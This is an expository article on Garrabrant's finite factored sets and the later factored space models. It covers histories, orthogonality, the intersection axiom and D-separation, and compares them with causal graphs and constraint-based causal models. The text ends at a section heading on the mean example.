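# Factored space models and other extensions of finite factored sets

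## Finite factored sets and the questions they left open

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible outcomes together with a choice of coordinates, much as row and column are coordinates for the squares of a chessboard. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the structure in 2021 to reason about cause and time without starting from arrows between variables. The small literature since then includes a restatement in terms of random variables, called factored space models, versions for infinitely many coordinates and for continuous quantities, and theorems that link the coordinates to the graphs of ordinary causal inference.

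### Probability and causal graphs

A sample space is the set of all possible outcomes, and an event is any subset of it. A partition divides the sample space into nonempty, non-overlapping parts that together contain every outcome. A random variable is a function that assigns a value to each outcome, and grouping the outcomes that share a value gives a partition. For most purposes here, a variable and its partition are interchangeable. Garrabrant used partitions, but most later work uses variables.

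Two variables are independent under a probability distribution if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other's values. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same holds once the third variable's value is known. Events A and B are independent given C when P(A ∩ C) · P(B ∩ C) = P(A ∩ B ∩ C) · P(C).

In a simple example, cloud, rain and wet pavement are yes-or-no variables. Half of all days are cloudy. Rain falls on 60% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. Whether or not it is cloudy, the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and, because of street cleaning, on 20% of dry ones. The pavement is therefore wet on 62% of cloudy days and 27% of clear days, so cloud and wetness are dependent. But they are independent given whether it rained, because cloud then makes no difference to the probability of wet pavement.

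The causal graph for this story is cloud → rain → wet pavement. A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables and whose arrows represent direct causal influence. The standard rule for reading independences off the graph is d-separation. A set of nodes d-separates two others if conditioning on the set blocks every path between them. If the two arrows at a middle node on a path point the same way along the path, or both point away from the node, conditioning on the node blocks the path. If both arrows point into the node, the path is blocked unless we condition on that node or something downstream of it. In the weather graph, rain d-separates cloud from wet pavement, which matches the numbers.

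A distribution satisfies the Markov condition for a graph if every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the distribution. It satisfies the faithfulness condition if every independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) follows common usage and calls a graph that meets both conditions a perfect map of the distribution. The weather graph is a perfect map of the weather numbers. Suppose instead that rain fell on 30% of days regardless of cloud. The Markov condition would still hold, but faithfulness would fail because cloud and rain would be independent despite the arrow between them.

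Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with causal graphs, used these ideas in reverse, to infer arrows from observed independences. This has limits even with three nodes. The weather graph with both arrows reversed has the same d-separations as the original, so no amount of data on these variables alone can distinguish the two. A graph with both arrows pointing into rain has different d-separations, and the data do determine the direction of its arrows. Statistics can therefore sometimes reveal what came first without experiments.

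### Coordinates in place of arrows

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objected that Pearl's method starts from a list of variables that somebody has to supply. If a doctor misidentifies a symptom, for example, the reasoning that follows may be sound but about the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start from just a sample space with a distribution on it, and to treat every variable definable there as a candidate. That means one variable for each partition, and even a set of four outcomes has 15 partitions. Many of these variables are deterministic functions of one another, which Pearl's methods can't handle well, at least without experimental data, so Garrabrant dropped the graph.

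His replacement is easiest to see on the set of two-bit strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three of its partitions split it into two halves:

| Outcome | X (first bit) | Y (second bit) | V (do the bits match?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, each with more than one part, such that every way of choosing one part from each partition picks out exactly one element. The partitions are called factors, and a finite factored set is a finite set together with one factorization of it. X and Y form a factorization of the four strings, since a first bit and a second bit together determine one string. X and V also form one, as do Y and V. For example, if the first bit is 0 and the bits differ, the string must be 01. The only other factorization has a single factor, which puts each string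 in its own part.

The name comes from arithmetic, since the sizes of the factors multiply to the size of the set. A set with a prime number of elements therefore has only one factorization, which has a single factor. Sets of composite size have more. Garrabrant counted 61 factorizations for a set of six elements and 13,638,241 for a set of twelve.

Given a factorization, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that suffices to compute it. If the factors are X (the first bit) and V (whether the two bits match), then X and V each have only themselves in their history. The history of Y, the second bit, contains both factors, because computing Y requires both X and V. If the factors are X and Y instead, V is the variable whose history contains both. Which bits are basic and which are derived therefore depends on the factorization, not on the four strings themselves.

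Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and one variable comes before another in time if its history is contained in the other's. Under the factors X and V, the first bit is orthogonal to V and comes strictly before the second bit. Time here is an ordering and doesn't involve a clock. If the factors are sources of randomness revealed one after another, in any order, the first bit is always determined no later than the second.

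Conditional orthogonality takes more care to define because information can link factors that were independent. If two coins are tossed and we learn only that they match, the first coin determines the second. The history of a variable given an event is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within the event and that the event does not link to any factor outside the set. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for each value of Z, their histories given that value are disjoint. Conditional orthogonality plays the role that d-separation plays for graphs, and it became structural independence in the 2024 paper.

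Garrabrant's fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects orthogonality to probability. A distribution belongs to a factored set if the set's factors are independent under it, so that the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of the parts that contain it, one from each factor. The theorem is that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third under every distribution that belongs to the factored set.

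The word "every" matters because two variables can be independent under one distribution without being orthogonal. Suppose the factors are the two bits, each set by tossing a fair coin. The first bit is then independent of V, since the coins match half the time whatever the first one shows. But their histories overlap, so they are not orthogonal. If the second coin is instead biased to show 0 on 51% of tosses, the coins match 51% of the time when the first shows 0 and 49% when it shows 1, so the first bit and V are no longer independent. Their independence depended on the exact odds, and under the theorem such a coincidence is not enough for orthogonality.

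Garrabrant used finite factored sets to infer the order of variables in time. Suppose we observe that X is orthogonal to V and that V is not constant. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in the history of X lies in the history of Y or of V. The histories of X and V are disjoint, so the history of X lies entirely within that of Y. The same argument with X and V swapped shows that the history of V also lies within that of Y. Because V is not constant, the history of Y contains more than the history of X, so X comes strictly before Y. This holds in every factored set that fits the two observations, including larger ones with hidden structure that the four strings do not record. A two-node graph of X and Y cannot determine their order, because an arrow in either direction implies no independence. The factored set argument can because it also uses V, a variable that people would not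 usually think to include.

The theorem concerns all distributions, but data come from only one. Inferring orthogonality from an observed independence therefore requires assuming that the independence is not accidental, which is another form of the faithfulness condition.

### What the 2021 work handed on

The paper closes with a long section on applications and future work, under the headings of inference, infinity and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about). Garrabrant warned that some of these directions would very likely be dead ends. Four of the problems recur in most of the later work.

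Nearly all the main results assume a finite set. With infinitely many factors, a variable may have no history, because there may be no smallest collection of factors sufficient to compute it. For example, suppose each outcome is a set of natural numbers, with one factor for each number recording whether it is in the set, and the variable is whether the set is finite or infinite. Changing the membership of finitely many numbers never changes the variable's value, so any finite collection of factors can be removed and the rest are still sufficient. But the variable can't be computed from no factors at all, so there is no smallest sufficient collection. If history is instead defined as the overlap of all the sufficient collections, it is empty here, and the variable is orthogonal to itself despite having two values.

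The same set poses a problem for the fundamental theorem. The event that the outcome is the empty set and the event that it is the set of all natural numbers each depend on every factor, and Garrabrant thought that a good definition should not make them orthogonal. Yet whenever the factors are independent, at least one of the two events must have probability zero, which makes the events independent. He offered three candidate definitions of orthogonality for such sets and preferred the one that first merges the factors into finitely many groups. He conjectured that the theorem still holds for infinite sets with only finitely many factors. He was partly motivated by physics. The ordering by history has no notion of a direct parent, and he hoped that this would suit continuous time, where there is always another moment between any two.

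The paper argues less about determinism and abstraction, presenting both as built into the framework and leaving a side-by-side comparison with causal graphs to others. It does suggest that the framework could help in judging concepts. For example, a symbol might be 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. In a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, one could instead describe the symbol by its number and by whether it is "bleen", meaning blue and 0 or green and 1. If number and colour are the factors, computing bleen requires both, so bleen counts as derived. This gives some content to the intuition that it is a worse concept.

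This does not work for the uniform distribution on four outcomes. There X, Y and V are independent in pairs, and the data give no reason to prefer any two of them over the third. No factored set can make all three pairs orthogonal. If X shares no factor with Y and none with V, it shares none with the two combined, but Y and V combined determine X. Garrabrant regarded this as a major obstacle to one of his hopes for the theory, finding causal order among logical statements from the probabilities a reasoner assigns to them.

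On inference from data, he did not know whether any algorithm can always decide if one variable must come before another, given a list of orthogonalities and non-orthogonalities. Searching through all models would work if there were a bound on how large a model one needs to check, but he had no such bound. He also thought it might be possible to infer the factors without using independences. A model with n two-valued factors has n adjustable probabilities, whereas an arbitrary distribution on more than n + 1 outcomes has more than n. The distributions that the model can produce therefore form a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all distributions, and the shape of that surface might reveal the factors.

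The last of the four is counterfactuals. A factored set has a natural operation for them, which keeps some of an outcome's coordinates and replaces the others. Garrabrant called it the chimera function, because it fuses parts of two outcomes into one. Suppose the factors are X and V, and the outcome is 00. To find what would have happened if the bits had differed, we keep the first bit and change V, which gives 01. If we ask instead what would have happened if the second bit had been 1, there are two possible answers. Changing V gives 01, while changing the first bit and keeping V gives 11, and the factored set does not determine which is right. Garrabrant called a variable counterfactable if its value fixes every factor in its history, which the second bit's value does not. He thought this explained why some counterfactual questions feel well posed and others do not. He also defined a weaker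 version of the condition for cases where the remaining ambiguity does not affect anything of interest.

The agency material builds on the same tools. Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and if, given that the event does not happen, its choice is also orthogonal to everything it cares about. The AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces the subject with a loop in which a chess player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, and the reply depends on the move. Garrabrant suggested treating the guess as a coarser variable than the reply, so that the guess can come before the move and the reply after it.

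### Who took them up

Daniel Filan recorded that interview in June 2021, and he also wrote two worked examples of conditional orthogonality. A writer who posts as Diffractor made the first serious attempt at the infinite case. *Countably Factored Spaces* (Diffractor, 2021) claimed that history, orthogonality and time all carry over to compact metric spaces with countably many factors. The post appeared on 9 September 2021, the same month as Garrabrant's paper, which had circulated earlier as a series of forum posts. Several expository pieces followed. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Finite Factored Sets*, lists toy examples by Thomas Kehrenberg, an introduction in pictures by Magdalena Wache, and a return to counterfactability by Garrabrant.

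In March 2022 Chris van Merwijk asked what the equivalent of Pearl's "do" operator, which forces a variable to take a value, would be in finite factored sets. Matthias G. Mayer later worked on continuous variables. He posted a counterexample for measurable spaces on 2 October 2023 and a version of the fundamental theorem for them on 12 November, according to GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* index.

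Several of these people worked together on the December 2024 paper. According to its statement of contributions, Garrabrant conceived the framework and found the first proof of the theorem. Sam Eisenstat developed precursor ideas and worked on the theory with him. Mayer recast the theory in terms of random variables and found a more elegant proof of the theorem, and Leon Lang developed the exposition of that proof. Wache worked out the relation to Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to causal graphs, and wrote most of the text. Holger Dell advised and edited. Mayer continued this work in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (July 2025).

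## Why causal graphs fail when one variable is a function of another

Garrabrant complained in 2021 that Pearl's methods cope badly with variables that are functions of one another. In the 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues supported this with a short proof that no causal graph is a perfect map of the following three variables: a list of numbers X, its mean Y, and Z, which equals Y plus independent noise. The mean is a macro-variable, a summary of more detailed variables. Temperature is another, since the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles.

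### A mean and a noisy copy of it

Two numbers are enough. Let X consist of two fair coin tosses, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. Let Y be their mean, and let the noise N be a third fair toss, also 0 or 1, independent of the other two. With Z = Y + N, there are eight equally likely outcomes:

| X₁ | X₂ | N | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1½ |
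| 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof needs three facts about this table. The first is that X is independent of Z given Y. If Y is 0 or 1, X has only one possible value, so knowing Z adds nothing. If Y is ½, X is 01 or 10, Z is ½ or 1½, and all four combinations are equally likely, so knowing Z doesn't help determine which coin landed on 1.

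Y is independent of Z given X, because Y has a single value once we know both coins, and a constant is independent of every variable.

Finally, Z depends on X and Y taken together. Z is 0 in one outcome out of eight, but when X is 00 and Y is 0, Z is 0 half the time.

The three facts hold however the coins are biased, provided each coin can land either way. So unlike the chance independence of cloud and rain, this independence doesn't disappear when the odds change slightly.

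### The intersection axiom

A notion of independence satisfies the intersection axiom if, whenever Z is independent of X given Y and of Y given X, Z is also independent of the pair (X, Y). In the axiom's general form, all three statements are also conditional on a further set of variables. The coin example violates the axiom because both premises are true and the conclusion is false. But d-separation always satisfies the axiom, so no graph has d-separations that exactly match these independences.

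We can check this directly for a graph whose only nodes are X, Y and Z. If an arrow joins two nodes, no conditioning set d-separates them. A perfect map would therefore have no arrow between X and Z or between Y and Z. Z would then be unconnected, which would wrongly make it independent of everything else.

Adding hidden nodes doesn't help. If a larger graph makes Z dependent on the pair (X, Y), some path runs from Z to X or Y without any node where two arrows meet head to head. If the path reaches X first, Y does not lie on the stretch from Z to X, so conditioning on Y cannot block it, and the graph does not imply that X is independent of Z given Y. If the path reaches Y first, the graph does not imply that Y is independent of Z given X. The same argument works if X₁ and X₂ have separate nodes.

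The obvious graph, X → Y → Z, satisfies the Markov condition and correctly implies that X is independent of Z given Y. But the arrow from Y to Z prevents the graph from implying that Y and Z are independent given X, so it violates faithfulness.

This can cause errors when learning graphs from data. Suppose a method starts with every pair of variables linked and deletes a link whenever the two variables are independent given some other variable. It would delete the link between X and Z because they are independent given Y, and the link between Y and Z because they are independent given X. This would leave Z isolated, although it depends strongly on both X and Y.

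### Why functions break the axiom

Probability itself obeys the intersection axiom much of the time. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, a paper first presented in 1988, listed it as a fifth property of independence that holds when all probabilities are strictly positive, alongside four that need no such condition. The argument for positive distributions is short. If Z is independent of X given Y, then P(z | x, y) = P(z | y). If Z is independent of Y given X, then P(z | x, y) = P(z | x). So for every pair (x, y) that can occur,

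P(z | x) = P(z | y).

If every pair (x, y) can occur, we can hold y fixed and vary x over all its values. The right-hand side, P(z | y), stays the same, so P(z | x) is the same for every x. By the same reasoning with x fixed, P(z | y) is the same for every y. Z is therefore independent of X and Y jointly.

In the coin example, X has four values and Y has three, but only four of the twelve pairs can occur: (00, 0), (01, ½), (10, ½) and (11, 1). The equation still holds for those four. It implies that Z has the same distribution given 01 as given 10, since both occur with Y = ½. But it doesn't relate 00 to 11, because that would require a pair such as (11, 0), which has probability zero. The distribution of Z can therefore differ between 00 and 11, and it does.

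Every function that takes at least two values creates such gaps, because each value of X rules out all but one value of Y. Geiger and Pearl's *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks* (1990) uses three copies of one variable as an even simpler counterexample to the axiom. Conditioning on any copy makes the other two constant and hence independent, yet each copy is completely dependent on the others.

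Filling the gaps by letting Y occasionally differ from the mean would remove the troublesome independence, but the mean itself would no longer be in the model. If Z still equaled Y plus noise, it would be evidence about whether Y differed from the mean, even to somebody who knew both coins. X → Y → Z could then be a perfect map again, but Y would be something like an unreliable measurement of the mean.

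Geiger and Pearl knew long before 2024 that many distributions have no perfect map, directed or undirected, and they described finding graphical representations that reduce this deficiency as an open challenge. Whether anyone had already overcome the limitation for deterministic variables by 2024 depends largely on an extension of d-separation from Geiger and Pearl's period.

### D-separation, with a capital D

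A variable that is a function of its parents in a graph satisfies more independences than the Markov condition implies. Geiger and Pearl pointed out that, given its parents, such a variable is independent of all the others, including its own descendants. Ordinary d-separation misses these extra independences because the arrows look the same whether a relationship is noisy or exact. Marking which nodes are deterministic and changing the rule for blocking paths fixes this. Verma and Pearl described such a rule, ID-separation, in 1988, and Geiger, Verma and Pearl presented D-separation in *Identifying Independence in Bayesian Networks* (1990).

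Shachter, in *Bayes-Ball*, restated the 1990 definition in a form that is easy to apply. Let K be the set of nodes we condition on. K fixes a node if the node is in K, or if the node is deterministic and K fixes all its parents. A path between two nodes is active if it meets two conditions:

- Every node on the path where two arrows meet head to head is in K or has a descendant in K.
- K fixes none of the other nodes on the path, including its two ends.

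K D-separates two sets of nodes if no active path joins them.

Under this definition, D-separation covers the mean example, although Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it does not. In the graph X → Y → Z, with Y marked as deterministic, conditioning on X fixes Y because X is Y's only parent. The only path from Y to Z then starts at a fixed node, which makes the path inactive, so X D-separates Y from Z. Conditioning on Y blocks the path from X to Z in the ordinary way, while conditioning on nothing leaves it open. D-separation gives all three results correctly, along with the remaining dependences among X, Y and Z, including that of X and Y given Z.

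The result also follows from Verma and Pearl's rule, which blocks a path when the conditioning set determines a node on it, and from Geiger and Pearl's remark about parents, which gives the independence of Y and Z without tracing any path, so it does not depend on Shachter's exact wording. The 2024 proof does not cover D-separation because D-separation, unlike d-separation, does not obey the intersection axiom. The proof still holds for ordinary causal graphs, but the sentence about D-separation appears to be a mistake.

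Redrawing the graph is a less successful solution. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013), a repost of a 1991 paper by Shachter, describes deterministic propagation, which replaces each arrow out of a deterministic node with arrows from that node's parents. In the mean example, it turns X → Y → Z into Y ← X → Z. Ordinary d-separation then shows that Y is independent of Z given X, but it no longer shows that X is independent of Z given Y. The paper includes a case in which propagation would have hidden an independence.

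### An independence that D-separation misses

The 2024 paper also claimed more broadly that variables can be independent without being D-separated. This is correct, but it needs a different example. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent coin tosses, let T be the pair (U₁, U₂), and let S be the first entry of T. The graph has arrows from U₁ and U₂ to T and from T to S, and T and S are both deterministic.

S is U₁ under another name, so it is independent of U₂ whatever the probabilities. But the path U₂ → T → S is active, because no two arrows on it meet head to head and we are conditioning on nothing. D-separation therefore does not detect the independence.

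D-separation misses the independence of S and U₂ because the graph records only which variables S is a function of, not the function itself. If S were the second entry of T, it would equal U₂, but the graph would be the same. Shachter gives the theorem that two sets of nodes are D-separated exactly when they are independent under every distribution that fits the graph, where the deterministic nodes may be any functions of their parents. D-separation finds that Y is independent of Z given X in the mean example because this holds for any function, whereas the independence of S and U₂ holds only for some. Mayer (2025), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, similarly notes that D-separation leaves these functions "in general position".

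A graph can reasonably omit independences that hold only for exact probabilities, such as the one between a fair coin flip and whether it matches another. But S and U₂ remain independent whatever the probabilities are, so this reason doesn't justify omitting their independence.

The mean example has the same problem if we add a variable W that is an imperfect reading of the second coin, X₂. X₁ and Y together determine X₂, since X₂ = 2Y − X₁, so X₂ is independent of W given X₁ and Y. But the definition treats a variable as fixed only if it is in the conditioning set or determined by its parents. X₂ has no parents in the graph and is not in the conditioning set {X₁, Y}, so the arrow from X₂ to W remains an active path.

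Changing the arrows may capture one independence but lose another. If we draw the arrow into S from U₁ instead of from T, d-separation correctly implies that S is independent of U₂, since the path between them now has two arrows meeting at T. But S and U₁ are also independent given T, because T determines both S and U₁. The original graph implied this, but the new one doesn't, because the path U₁ → S stays active when we condition on T.

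D-separation also applies only to the nodes of a given graph, and Mayer observes that it provides no criterion for arbitrary variables defined on that graph. The eight outcomes of the coin example have 4,140 partitions, and each partition is a variable one might ask about. To ask about a variable that is missing from the graph, one must add it as a node and choose its parents, which raises the same problems as choosing parents for S.

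### Adding the function as a constraint

Other researchers approached deterministic relationships through interventions. They start from the structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. To model an intervention, they replace a variable's equation with a chosen value. The standard theory allows this for any combination of variables at once, which makes no sense when some of them are functions of others. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives cholesterol as an example. If total cholesterol is the sum of the LDL and HDL levels, nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180.

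*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) replaces structural equations with causal constraints. Each constraint consists of a function, a constant that the function must equal, and a list of the sets of variables one can intervene on with the constraint still applying. For example, the constraint that supply minus demand equals zero applies when nobody intervenes and when somebody sets supply, demand or both, but not when somebody sets the price. An ordinary structural equation is a constraint that applies unless somebody sets the variable on its left-hand side.

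A definition or law of nature is a constraint that stays active under every intervention. For a fixed quantity of ideal gas in a fixed volume, pressure and temperature determine each other. A structural causal model would have to contain this law twice, as an equation for pressure and as an equation for temperature. Setting both variables would delete both equations, so the model would allow values that violate the law. If the law is instead a constraint that is always active, an intervention that sets such values has no solution.

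Blom and colleagues focused mainly on systems that settle into equilibrium, and they proved that structural causal models can't always describe these. In their example, an enzyme binds to a substrate, and the resulting complex breaks down into a product and free enzyme. The final concentrations depend on the initial total of free and bound enzyme. But interventions that fix three of the four concentrations determine the equation for the fourth, and none of the four equations obtained this way includes the initial amounts. The equations therefore have many solutions and don't determine which one the reaction reaches. A causal constraints model can add the constraint that the total of free and bound enzyme stays at its initial value unless someone intervenes on either.

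Beckers and colleagues extended structural equations with constraints that specify which combinations of values are permitted. They also let some variables have no equation, so that a constraint alone can determine them. In one example, the temperature is 35 °C, a patient suffers heatstroke at 40 °C or above, and a constraint relates Celsius to Fahrenheit. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 leaves the model with no solution, because an equation still holds the Celsius variable at 35. Any statement about the result is then vacuously true, including that the patient is fine. So they introduced an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. After disconnecting the Celsius variable, setting Fahrenheit to 104 makes Celsius 40, and the patient has heatstroke.

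The same operation works for the two coins and their mean. If we disconnect both coins from whatever determines them and set Y to 1, both coins must be 1. If we set Y to ½, the coins can be either 01 or 10. This ambiguity doesn't affect Z, which depends on the coins only through Y. It matters more for cholesterol, because LDL contributes to plaque in the arteries while HDL helps clear LDL out of them, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind went up.

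Both frameworks can thus include a mean alongside the numbers it summarises, and can be used to work out what happens when somebody sets the mean. One can write Y = (X₁ + X₂)/2 in either framework, but neither has a rule for deriving from it that X is independent of Z given Y. Blom and colleagues left the independence structure of their models out of scope, and acknowledged that the models lack the intuitive graphical reading of structural causal models. Beckers and colleagues supplied a complete set of axioms for reasoning about the results of interventions, but not about independence. Garrabrant and colleagues object that neither approach has a counterpart to d-separation, and that both add constraints to a fixed list of variables instead of treating every function of those variables as a variable too.

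## Factored spaces and the history of a variable

Causal graphs fail on the mean example because an ordinary arrow doesn't record that the mean is a function of the numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues instead define every variable as a function on a single product of sets. One can then find out how variables depend on one another by checking which coordinates each function uses.

### A product of sets and a map to the data

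Let I be a finite set of indices, and let Ωᵢ be a finite set for each index i. The factored space Ω consists of all ways to choose one element from each of these sets:

Ω = ∏ Ωᵢ, with i running over I.

An outcome ω is a list with one entry ωᵢ per index. The background variable Uᵢ reads off a single entry, so Uᵢ(ω) = ωᵢ. A probability distribution P on Ω is a factorizing distribution if the background variables are independent under it, which means that for every outcome

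P(ω) = ∏ P(Uᵢ = ωᵢ).

A variable is any function on Ω. A variable Y is derived from a variable X if Y = f(X) for some function f, that is, if any two outcomes with the same value of X also have the same value of Y. Every variable on Ω is derived from the full list of background variables.

Data enter through an observation map. Suppose we observe O, which has the distribution Q. A factored space model of Q is a factored space Ω with a function g from Ω to the possible values of O, such that some factorizing distribution P satisfies

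P({ω : g(ω) = o}) = Q(o) for every value o.

The model for the earlier example of cloud, rain and wet pavement has three indices, c, r and w. The entry at c is "cloudy" or "clear", with probability ½ each. The entry at r specifies how rain depends on cloud, and is "rain in any case" (10%), "rain only if cloudy" (50%) or "no rain" (40%). The entry at w specifies how the pavement depends on rain, and is "wet in any case" (20%), "wet only if it rains" (70%) or "dry in any case" (10%). This makes 18 outcomes, and the observation map sends each to one of the eight combinations of cloud, rain and wetness. Rain falls on 10% + 50% = 60% of cloudy days and on 10% of clear ones, as required, and the pavement figures are also correct.

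Rain has no coordinate of its own here because it depends on cloud, and coordinates have to be independent. Garrabrant told AXRP that, in general, if a later variable is partly a function of an earlier one, there is one factor for whatever goes into the earlier variable and another for the extra randomness in the later one. Nobody observes that extra randomness directly. On a cloudy day with rain, for example, the observations are the same whether the entry at r is "rain in any case" or "rain only if cloudy".

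Every distribution on finitely many values has a factored space model, because we can use a single index whose set contains all possible observations. So we learn nothing about the world from the fact that a model exists. Models differ in the independences they imply, and the model with a single index implies only trivial ones, in which one of the variables is constant.

### From partitions to functions

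In the 2021 version, a factor was a partition, so a factorization was a set of sets of sets, and the history of a variable was a subset of the factorization. Daniel Filan remarked in the AXRP interview that such nested sets get confusing after a while. In the 2024 version, a factor is an index with a function attached, and a history is a set of indices.

Mayer had made this change by the autumn of 2023, in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, a post that presents his bachelor's thesis. He started from the factors as sets and took their Cartesian product, which he called a factor space, and he replaced partitions with functions that he called features. The structures are the same as Garrabrant's. Given a product, grouping the outcomes by their i-th entry gives one partition for each index i, and these partitions form a factorization. Given a factorization, we can treat each outcome as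 a choice of one part from each factor. The only difference is that a product can have a coordinate with a single value, while the 2021 definition excludes factors with a single part, but this is harmless because no variable depends on such a coordinate.

Mayer thought functions were the more natural language and used them in the thesis. He extended Garrabrant's two examples of inferring time to groups (sets with an operation that behaves much like addition), proved that inference is decidable (which Garrabrant had left open), translated causal graphs and interventions into factor spaces, and proposed an extension to infinite sets for the unconditional case. He also gave another definition of conditional history, discussed below.

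Garrabrant described the idea behind the observation map on the AXRP podcast in 2021, when he said that the data might give a distribution over the elements of the factored set or over a function of them. The 2024 paper includes the map in its definition of a model. This matters for variables such as the response of rain to cloud, which are defined on Ω but are not functions of the observations.

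### Why determining a variable is not enough

A set of indices J determines a variable X if X takes the same value on any two outcomes that agree on J. Without conditioning, the history of X, written H(X), is the smallest set of indices that determines X. An index belongs to H(X) exactly when changing an outcome's entry at that index, with all others held fixed, can change X.

The history of X given an event C can't be defined in the same way, as the smallest set of indices that determines X among the outcomes in C, because there may be no smallest set. For example, let U₁ and U₂ be two coins, and let C = {00, 11} be the event that they show the same face. Within C, the sets {1} and {2} each determine U₁, but their intersection, the empty set, does not.

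Choosing one of the candidates by hand makes the problem worse. In the same coin example, Mayer points out that we could assign {1} to the first coin and {2} to the second, since each set determines its coin's value. These sets are disjoint, so the coins should be independent given C, but given C they are equal.

The trouble is that C ties the two coordinates together, and a definition that asks only about determination ignores the tie. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. For a set of indices J, write C_J for the set of all lists of J-entries that occur in C, and write J′ for the indices outside J. The set J disintegrates C if

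C = C_J × C_J′.

J disintegrates C if any combination of J-entries that occurs in C can be paired with any combination of the remaining entries that occurs in C, without leaving C. Equivalently, for any two outcomes in C, the outcome with the J-entries of the first and the remaining entries of the second is also in C. The event that the two coins match fails this test for J = {1}, because combining 00 with 11 gives 01. Only the empty set and {1, 2} disintegrate this event.

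The product condition corresponds to independence between the two groups of coordinates, as Mayer explains. If C is a product of this kind, then under any factorizing distribution that gives C a positive probability,

P(ω | C) = P(U_J = ω_J | U_J ∈ C_J) · P(U_J′ = ω_J′ | U_J′ ∈ C_J′),

where U_J is the list of background variables with indices in J. The two groups are thus independent given C. Conversely, suppose they are independent given C under a distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability. Then each list in C_J can occur with each list in C_J′, so every such combination must already belong to C.

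J generates X given C if J disintegrates C and determines X within C. The history of X given C, written H(X | C), is the smallest set that generates X given C. For the matching coins, neither {1} nor {2} generates U₁ or U₂ given C, so H(U₁ | C) = H(U₂ | C) = {1, 2}, and the histories overlap as they should.

### Why a smallest set exists

It remains to show that a smallest generating set always exists. The full index set I generates every variable, so there is at least one generating set. Since I has finitely many subsets, it is enough to prove that the intersection of any two generating sets is also a generating set.

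Suppose J and K both generate X given C, and let ω and ω′ be outcomes in C. Let ω¹ have the K-entries of ω and the other entries of ω′. K disintegrates C, so ω¹ lies in C. K also determines X within C, and ω¹ agrees with ω on K, so X(ω¹) = X(ω).

Let ω² take its J-entries from ω¹ and all its other entries from ω′. By the same reasoning, with J in place of K, ω² lies in C and X(ω²) = X(ω¹) = X(ω). The entries of ω² come from ω at the indices in both J and K, and from ω′ everywhere else. So J ∩ K passes the mixing test and disintegrates C.

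For the second requirement, suppose that ω and ω′ agree on J ∩ K. Then ω² = ω′, and X(ω′) = X(ω). So J ∩ K determines X within C, which completes the proof.

The proof fails with the naive definition. In the matching coins example, with J = {1}, K = {2}, ω = 00 and ω′ = 11, the outcome ω¹ is 10. This outcome is not in C, so nothing we know about X within C applies to it.

The union of generating sets also generates, but a set that contains a generating set may not. For example, if three coins are tossed and C is the event that the first two match, then given C, both {3} and {1, 2, 3} generate the third coin. The set {1, 3} lies between them and determines the third coin, but it doesn't generate it, because it includes the first coin without the second. Garrabrant noted that this differs from the unconditional case, where adding factors to a generating set always gives another generating set.

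An event C divides the indices into blocks that it ties together, which are {1, 2} and {3} in the three-coin example. The sets that disintegrate C are exactly the unions of these blocks. If we treat each block as a single coordinate, C becomes a product of one set per block, and the history of X given C consists of the blocks that X depends on. Garrabrant described such a construction on AXRP, in which one merges as few factors as possible until the event is rectangular and then looks for orthogonality among the factors that remain. Mayer's reformulation also defines conditional histories through a factor space on the event itself.

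Conditioning can enlarge a history, as with the matching coins, or shrink it. For example, the history of a coin given that it shows 1 is empty. In general, H(X | C) is empty exactly when X is constant on C, because the empty set disintegrates every event but determines only constants.

### Rules for pairs and for single values

Two rules save most of the work of computing histories. The first concerns two variables taken together:

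H((X, Y) | C) = H(X | C) ∪ H(Y | C).

Any set that generates the pair also generates each variable, so the pair's history contains the histories of both variables. In the other direction, the union of the two histories disintegrates C and determines both variables, so it generates the pair.

The second rule expresses the history of a variable in terms of its individual values. Let 1_{X=x} be the variable that is 1 when X = x and 0 otherwise. Then H(X | C) is the union of H(1_{X=x} | C) over all values x. This follows from the rule for pairs, because knowing X is the same as knowing, for every x, whether X = x. The rule lets us speak of the history of an event as well as of a variable.

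It also follows that a derived variable never has a larger history than the variable it comes from. If Y = f(X), the pair (X, Y) carries the same information as X, so H(X | C) = H(X | C) ∪ H(Y | C), and therefore H(Y | C) is a subset of H(X | C).

### Every history in the mean example

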